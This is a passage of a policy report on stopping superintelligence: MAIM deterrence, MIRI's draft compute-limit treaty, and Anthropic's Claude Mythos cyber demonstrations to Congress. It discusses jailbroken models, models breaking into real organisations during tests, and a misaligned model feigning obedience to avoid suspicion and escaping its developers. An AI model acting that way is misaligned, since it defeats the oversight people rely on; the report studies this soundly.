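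Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily bury them. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that protecting everything would take time a racing state can't spare.

Even a capable saboteur may not deter anyone. Let $G$ be what a state gains from winning the race, $C$ the cost of the project, $d$ the chance that sabotage stops it, and $K$ any further punishment. If staying out of the race is worth 0, the state is deterred only when

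$$(1 - d)G < C + K, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > 1 - \frac{C + K}{G}.$$

With $G = 100$, $C = 5$ and no further punishment, sabotage must have more than a 95% chance of working to deter a state. If attackers also threaten harm worth 45, a 50% chance is enough. The required chance rises with the value of the prize, which supporters of MAIM say is world domination. It is higher still if staying out means that somebody else wins.

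Threatening broader punishment would therefore make deterrence work better, but it would also make war more likely. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats. Rehman and his RAND colleagues make the related objection that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try to continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods if threats focused on recursion. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that no state would dare to race.

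MAIM also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects vulnerable. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might advise laboratories against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor their work and stop it without missiles. But criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses to steal the system, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself treats terrorists with powerful AI as a major danger.

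MAIM can discourage a state from building a dangerous AI system, but sabotage has to happen before the system escapes its developers. Bombing a data centre may achieve little if copies are already running elsewhere. *We're all going to die?*, a 2026 blog post by a political scientist, doubts that nuclear theory carries over to AI, because deterrence requires the capacity to hurt and it isn't clear that anyone could deter an AI.

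### Whether an attack would lead to war

Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough. In Arnold's account of how this could go wrong, the Americans have a reason to attack first if they think the Chinese are about to attack, and the Chinese know this.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth compares the rivalry to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. He thinks this fits AI better than the stable deterrence of the Cold War, because each side can raise the risk of a disaster that neither wants.

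Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and they think a ladder of small, early steps would make a sudden war less likely. But the ladder controls escalation only if the other side sees each step as a limited warning. A government that has just lost a data centre may treat the loss as an attack on its economy and retaliate.

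Fear of this could also deter the saboteur. Delaney observes that cyberattacks between states are already common, but physical attacks on a nuclear-armed rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives

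$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

Delaney describes this 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his definitions, that chance should be at least 42%, because the first two steps already include the delay. The 25% is better read as the chance that the United States also gives in. These figures rest on one analyst's guesses, and a six-month delay is far short of what either Critch or Yudkowsky wants.

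The standoff doesn't look stable in formal models either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI. This somewhat supports Critch, since officials have to know about a shared danger before it can change what they do.

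### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep watching the other and investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies harder to hurt, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and dispersed data centres. MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so they and Mazarr give governments opposite advice about defending those projects.

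*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. It states that its strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI progress.

The choice depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields advancing long before others, so that no single moment would give one country control. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Delaney and Peter Wildeford also question whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

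Gradual progress would make a surprise attack less tempting, but a misaligned superintelligence would still be dangerous. If the premises that Critch and Yudkowsky share are correct, resilience leaves the main problem unsolved, because both countries could keep building until one of them lost control of its AI.

### Whether any government has adopted the idea

As of October 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, argued that the United States must clearly warn rivals about destabilising projects. The Center for AI Safety has campaigned for policymakers to implement the strategy.

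In early 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not expect a sudden strategic defeat and saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

American policy has continued to favour racing. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, contrasts MAIM's warning with an executive order of November 2025 that compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins."

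If MAIM described how states already behave, such statements should have provoked at least a threat from China. Around the same time, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, but he didn't threaten an attack. Covert sabotage might leave no public trace, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that none has happened, but a policy of sabotage can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

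## The proposed treaty to ban superintelligence

MIRI, which developed the pivotal-act idea, now wants states to agree in advance that nobody will build superintelligence. Under MAIM, by contrast, every state could work on it until a rival stopped it.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a response to the open letter that had asked for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short, because working out how to make superintelligence safe could take decades. He wanted an international agreement under which governments would track GPUs and stop all large training runs. In an often-quoted passage, he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to make such runs less likely. The article came up at a White House press briefing.

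MIRI changed its priorities the same year. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. But ChatGPT had made many people, including policymakers, more willing to discuss the danger, and Bourgon saw a "glimmer of hope" that governments would act. MIRI would therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research, and work towards an international halt. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI as more hopeful about such agreements only "relatively speaking". In May, Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would be enough.

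Bourgon's second reason supports Critch's prediction that surprising capabilities would win over outsiders. The reaction to ChatGPT helped convince even MIRI that outsiders were worth persuading.

These reasons are practical and don't imply a moral objection to pivotal acts. A pivotal act needs an aligned AGI, and MIRI doesn't expect anyone to have one in time. Bourgon still hoped that humanity might take on a "megaproject" to end the period of greatest danger, which is also the purpose of a pivotal act. Rob Bensinger's position also shifted. In 2022 he gave pivotal processes little chance of saving the world, but by June 2024 he was proposing that the United States lead an international alliance to halt progress, according to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024). This doesn't show that he thought any better of treaties, since he could have come to think even less of pivotal acts.

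Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also changed the order of an older plan. In Arbital's example, an AGI creates emulated researchers, who then solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares now think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They want governments to stop AI first, and alignment to wait until human minds have been enhanced, perhaps by emulation.

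One reader of Bourgon's statement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. Losing that research would be serious only if it had a fair chance of succeeding in time, which MIRI denies.

### What the treaty would ban

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Soon afterwards, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe to build and strong public support for building it.

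In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out how a prohibition might work. David Abecassis is the critic who wanted MAIM to draw its line at chips. The draft treaty has fifteen articles, and the team calls its numbers best guesses.

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later, and a technical body under it would run inspections.

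The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Illegal |
| Other runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
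| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No controls |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about three times as much compute to train as the treaty would allow. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but couldn't train them much further.

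To enforce these limits, governments would keep track of the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its unit of measurement, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters and move them where necessary. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI services on them.

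Inspectors and cameras at each site would check what the chips were doing. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training a model requires much faster links between chips than running one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would also monitor chip factories. This is easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

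### How long sixteen chips would need

The limit on unregistered chips is useful only if nobody can easily break the training limit while staying below it. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it manages 40% of that during training, sixteen of them will reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

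which is about five years.

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Their estimate is the better test, since someone violating the treaty would choose the fastest method and the treaty counts 8-bit operations in full. Two years is still a long time to train a model that would need less training compute than DeepSeek-V3.

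The limit on further training is much easier to break because it is ten times lower. On the same assumptions, sixteen unregistered chips could exceed it in about ten weeks. This looks like a real weakness, since anyone who wanted to improve a powerful model secretly would probably start from one that is already available.

Larger clusters would be illegal outside declared facilities, but governments would have to find the undeclared ones. The table lists the draft's assessment of how hard this is, alongside the time each cluster would need to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

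| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time at 16 bits, 40% use | Time at 8 bits, 50% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite hard | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 3 days | 1 day |

Hidden clusters of a few hundred chips are the main worry, because they could exceed the limit within months and governments might well miss them. The low limit provides some protection, since exceeding it doesn't immediately produce anything dangerous. Even 1,000 hidden chips would need about three years to reach SB 53's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP.

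### What better algorithms would do to the limits

All these times assume that training methods stay the same. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. To give the same protection, the chip limit would have to fall as fast, from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

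The treaty would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

The ban would have to be very effective. If the computation needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the limit shrinks to a single chip after

$$t = \frac{\ln 16}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

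At the recent rate, $g = 3$, this takes two and a half years. If the ban reduced $g$ to 1.5, it would take about seven. A halt of almost thirty years would require $g = 1.1$, so the ban would have to stop nearly all progress. One discovery could also undo years of restraint. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar advance would reduce the five years in the calculation above to about eight months.

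To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would keep track of researchers by interviewing them, following where they work, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. These measures might expose a large secret project, but the draft concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could escape notice while trying a new approach to AI.

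American law would be another obstacle. The draft's model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

### Whether the leaders could police each other

If a state suspected a secret project, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such visits a year.

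But the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. The draft does not take away the vote of a member under suspicion, so either country could block a challenge inspection of its own territory and stop the council from finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch tried to abolish the veto on punishment in 1946 for much the same reason.

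The veto wouldn't affect the permanent inspections at declared sites, and each power would still have its own spies. The treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But if the evidence pointed to a secret Chinese or American project, the accuser would have to accept the violation or use force.

### States that stay outside

A state that didn't join the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though it might still rent monitored chips in member countries. If it tried to build superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not annex territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

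A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Members could still attack it if it later started building superintelligence.

These provisions resemble Critch's Idea A, because states would hold the weapons and a public rule would govern their use. They would also allow an attack on a country that had never agreed to the rule. Scher and colleagues call this self-defence under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is hard to describe as one. They cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The draft acknowledges that North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, is a less encouraging example.

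Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had already provoked an argument about enforcing a ban by force. One reader was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit themselves to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers, and saw this as crude utilitarian reasoning. Others answered that every law is backed by force, and that a government that says exactly what it would bomb is less likely to have to bomb it.

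How much risk is worth taking to strike an AI project depends on how dangerous the project is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. That is a good reason to accept the drawbacks of a treaty, but the 10% is an estimate for AI development as a whole, and a strike stops only one project. Suppose the project adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and bombing it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Bombing is then worthwhile only if extinction is more than five times as bad as the war. Many people would say it is, since extinction also rules out all future generations, but they might not trust the estimates enough to act on them. The decision is much easier for Yudkowsky, who thinks the project would almost certainly kill everyone.

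### Whether a halt would last long enough

The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. This could take decades.

A treaty with no end date can still end. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one banning most intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States withdrew from it 32 years later. If a halt on AI had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 54% chance of lasting twenty years and a 30% chance of lasting forty.

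One defender of pivotal acts made a similar point in a forum discussion. He thought that a moratorium with ordinary enforcement would probably end before alignment was solved, and wanted to use limited AI systems to strengthen enforcement and speed up alignment research. Another participant replied that using AI tools that powerful would take governments by surprise, and that the loss of trust could make a catastrophe more likely. The defender answered that a government-backed moratorium that worked would itself be a pivotal act. In the terms of this debate, it would be closer to a pivotal process, since many states would have to keep it going.

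The halt might end before researchers could enhance human intelligence. One reader of MIRI's strategy statement thought brain emulation was many decades away. Another wanted to start building the field immediately, so that its researchers would be ready to use even a short pause. A third warned that even a kind person could accidentally destroy humanity after running as a superintelligent emulation for what felt like millions of years.

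Some AI companies hope to avoid a long halt by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Yudkowsky objects to weak pivotal acts on the same grounds. Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, so a treaty that eventually failed could still have been worth signing. But if members had stockpiled chips in the meantime, its collapse could start a faster race than the one it had stopped. The draft lets the council limit chip production to prevent this.

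### Power and politics

A body that controls the world's AI chips and tracks researchers could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but it is less relevant on MIRI's own view that whoever builds superintelligence soon will lose control of it. On that view, the stronger defence of the treaty is that oppression is better than extinction, which defenders of a pivotal act also have to argue.

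The treaty would also require the United States to give up its lead in AI, which is close to what Baruch and his team refused to do with the bomb. China might be suspicious of the treaty too. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, a commenter writing as a Chinese reader said that experts in China did not believe AI would cause extinction. The commenter thought Beijing would see any such treaty as an attempt to hold China back, since the United States already restricted its access to chips. Someone replied that hardly anyone in the United States had taken the danger seriously three years earlier either.

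Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. They outline a slower path that starts with joint declarations, hotlines and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then tell each other about their data centres and give notice of large training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. Each early step would be useful even if the next one never happened. The limits would need a president willing to stop an industry his country leads, and President Trump still favours racing.

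## Claude Mythos Preview shown to officials and lawmakers, 2026

In 2026, four years after Critch's post, Anthropic tried something close to what he had suggested. On 7 April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public because the model was so skilled at breaking into computers. Over the following weeks, the company briefed officials and demonstrated the model to members of Congress. Anthropic presented Mythos as a danger, whereas Altman had presented GPT-4 as a clever product when he showed it privately to Congress.

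### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times.

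Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, and by then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

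Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. About two months later, in early June, it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra protections against hacking.

### An independent test

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model. The main exercise in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

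Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

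A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by chance almost one time in five. The newer version also finished a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

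This test is better evidence than anything that happened in Congress because the institute designed it, published the failures along with the successes, and had no product to sell.

### The demonstration to the House committee

On 13 May, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview behind closed doors. Logan Graham, from the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, led it with a colleague. According to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, several of the most relevant members missed it, including the committee's senior Democrat and the leaders of both parties on its cybersecurity subcommittee.

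Representative Lou Correa said afterwards that Anthropic had shown lawmakers "how to break into my bank account" (Nickel and Miller, *New era of cyber threats*, 2026). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, gave a fuller account to Punchbowl News in June. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic asked the model to look for a weakness in a bank and drain the accounts, and that it did so. The model then found and repaired the flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he said (The News International, *It's scary*, 2026).

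Neither man said whether the bank was real. It was almost certainly a mock-up, since emptying real customers' accounts would have meant committing a crime in front of a congressional committee, and nobody has reported a victim. Anthropic had also used a simulated attack in a 2025 demonstration to a House committee, according to a machine-written summary by Citizen Portal. A mock-up may have much weaker defences than a real bank, so the demonstration proved less about banks than Garbarino's description suggests.

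Other outlets added to the story as they repeated it. Politico's *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington* reports Correa as saying that the tool easily broke into his own account, which is much more than he originally said. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) adds that Anthropic's demonstration included a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker.

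The kidnapping plan came from a different event. On 22 April, researchers backed by the Department of Homeland Security had let members of Congress question AI models without safeguards, and did not tell them the models' names. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces a report in which Garbarino describes asking one of the models how to kidnap a member of Congress and getting an answer in under three seconds.

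A demonstration is meant to let outsiders see something for themselves instead of taking the developer's word for it, but it does this only for the people in the room. Garbarino thought 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was happening in AI, and most of them could learn about the demonstration only from accounts like these.

### What the people who saw it did next

The executive branch had acted first. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that officials encouraged the banks to run the model on their own systems, and that Goldman Sachs,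 Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were soon testing it.

The regulators had less access than the banks. The Federal Reserve had no access to the model for at least three months after warning the industry about it, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). In a 3 June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), a senator asked the Treasury what it was doing about AI-enabled attacks and complained that the government had cut the number of bank examiners. Regulators declined to give a House committee details of how the largest banks were using Mythos, according to Punchbowl News' *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*.

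Lawmakers responded to the demonstration mostly by asking for access. Garbarino wanted the model for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the committee, wanted state governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to have such tools too. The cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing in June, with witnesses from Google, an AI industry body, a security company and a digital rights group.

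Garbarino welcomed an executive order from President Trump on AI and cybersecurity that gave CISA a role. Sherman, Areas Munhoz and Brody noted in Punchbowl's newsletter that the order still relied on a largely voluntary approach. Garbarino also supported a draft federal framework by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought federal law should override some state rules. He wanted guardrails on models and government help in testing them, but said, "I don't think we should slow down." Asked what Congress should do, he answered, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is."

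As of late October 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law or set aside new money in response. The demonstration did produce interest, a hearing and support for testing. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of other publicity about Mythos, since the banks' meeting came five weeks earlier and many officials had briefings elsewhere.

The strongest reaction in Congress came later, in September, after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. Solender (2026) describes lawmakers' alarm at these warnings in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. As in 2023, members of Congress heard about the largest danger from people who worked on AI, while the demonstrations they had seen concerned a smaller one.

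### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government once moved quickly to stop an Anthropic model. After Fable 5 was released to the public in June, Amazon warned officials that its researchers might have found a way around the model's safeguards, according to an article on the website of Rep. Liccardo's office. The administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline.

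Anthropic disputed how serious Amazon's findings were. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse the decision. Some House members demanded an explanation. The administration lifted the restrictions after 19 days, according to Axios. It also slowed the release of an OpenAI model, which Axios called "the Mythos treatment".

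Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubted that governments would act at all, but officials took a leading company's best public model off the market within days of its release, without waiting for Congress. In that respect, the episode is encouraging for Critch. Months of publicity about Mythos had probably made officials more willing to believe a warning. But a specific report about one product prompted them to act, and it came from Amazon, which sells AI services and was a partner in Project Glasswing.

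The restriction also fell far short of the rule that Critch's proposal needs. It lasted less than three weeks and covered only the use of a model, so Anthropic could keep training the next one. Bensinger's worry about slowing only the careful developers applied here too, since Anthropic had voluntarily held back the original model and its rivals could keep working.

### Whether Anthropic profits from seeming dangerous

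The American Bazaar noted that some people suspected from the beginning that the limited release was hype or a way to sell the model to large companies. Alarm among Treasury officials helps advertise a model to banks' security departments, and any regulation that follows may favour established companies, as Schaake had warned about Altman's licensing proposal.

Anthropic also had a more immediate reason to impress officials. In February, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products. A federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's plea against the label the day after the Mythos announcement, according to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting*. Three weeks later, Axios (2026) reported that the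 White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the label. Members of the House committee, who might help Anthropic win back the government as a customer, asked about the dispute at the demonstration.

Anthropic answered sceptics of its claims with evidence that others could check. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had confirmed and repaired the flaws it described. For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the documents describing them. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it matches.

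Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and took a position between the two sides. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some critics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that many of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

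The evidence on *finding* flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws, partly because Anthropic was paying, so older models might have found many of the same ones. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

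Anthropic therefore seems to have been right that the model was a large advance, but to have made part of that advance look bigger than it was. A legislator watching a demonstration couldn't have told which part was overstated, because she would have seen the model find and exploit a flaw in one sequence, with no older model for comparison.

The company's interest also affects what it withholds. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, members of Congress asked it for details. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning".

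By October, Anthropic was also proposing legislation to Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained policies the company had openly advocated since June.

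The draft would give the government legal power to block a dangerous model, and it lists loss of control as a reason to do so. It would also make it harder for the administration to repeat what it did to Fable 5, since a possible way around the safeguards might not amount to an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Legislators would have to judge whether this limit is meant to prevent arbitrary bans or to protect Anthropic's sales, and Anthropic, which taught them about the danger, is not neutral on that question.

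### Officials who want the tool for themselves

Officials frightened by a demonstration may want the system for their own side, and the House committee reacted in much this way. An aide who attended said the demonstration "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). Another attendee told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage in AI, which mostly meant computing power. The National Security Agency already had Mythos, and the Defense Department said it was using the model to look for vulnerabilities, despite its own blacklist.

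A government can sensibly want a tool that repairs software without wanting a weapon. If its rivals will soon have similar models, it should find the flaws in its water systems before they do. But the same model also finds flaws in other countries' systems, and outsiders can't easily tell which use an intelligence agency intends.

Anthropic's presentation encouraged this reaction. The demonstration ended with the model repairing the flaw, which made more access look like the remedy. Anthropic said in its April announcement that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead" in AI. Someone who accepts that will naturally conclude that slowing down is dangerous. Garbarino asked when China would catch up and said that it could be only six to twelve months behind. If his shorter estimate was right, the lead was almost gone a little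 over five months after the demonstration, when Congress was still considering drafts.

The demonstration may therefore have raised enmity, in the race model's sense, by vividly showing members what a rival could do with the same system. If Anthropic had wanted a joint limit with China, it would have needed to show a danger that an American lead doesn't remove.

### What obedience can show about control

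Loss of control is one such danger, but the bank demonstration did not show it, because Mythos emptied the accounts on instructions from Anthropic's staff. The British institute also stressed that it had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. Both cases showed that the model could do harm on request, while Critch and Yudkowsky worry mainly about a system that does harm when nobody wants it to.

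Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference clear. Let $M$ mean that the model is misaligned, $A$ that it is aligned, and $E$ that it breaks into a test bank when its developer asks. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid A)}.$$

In a safe test, an aligned model would do as its developer asked, and so would a misaligned model acting to avoid suspicion. The last fraction is therefore close to 1, and a legislator who thought before the test that there was a 10% chance of misalignment should still think so afterwards.

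She should, however, expect a misaligned model to do more damage. A system that escaped its developers would have to break into other people's computers, keep its access and perhaps obtain money, and the demonstration suggested that it might be able to do all three. Of the two halves of the case for worrying about loss of control, capability is the one a developer can safely demonstrate.

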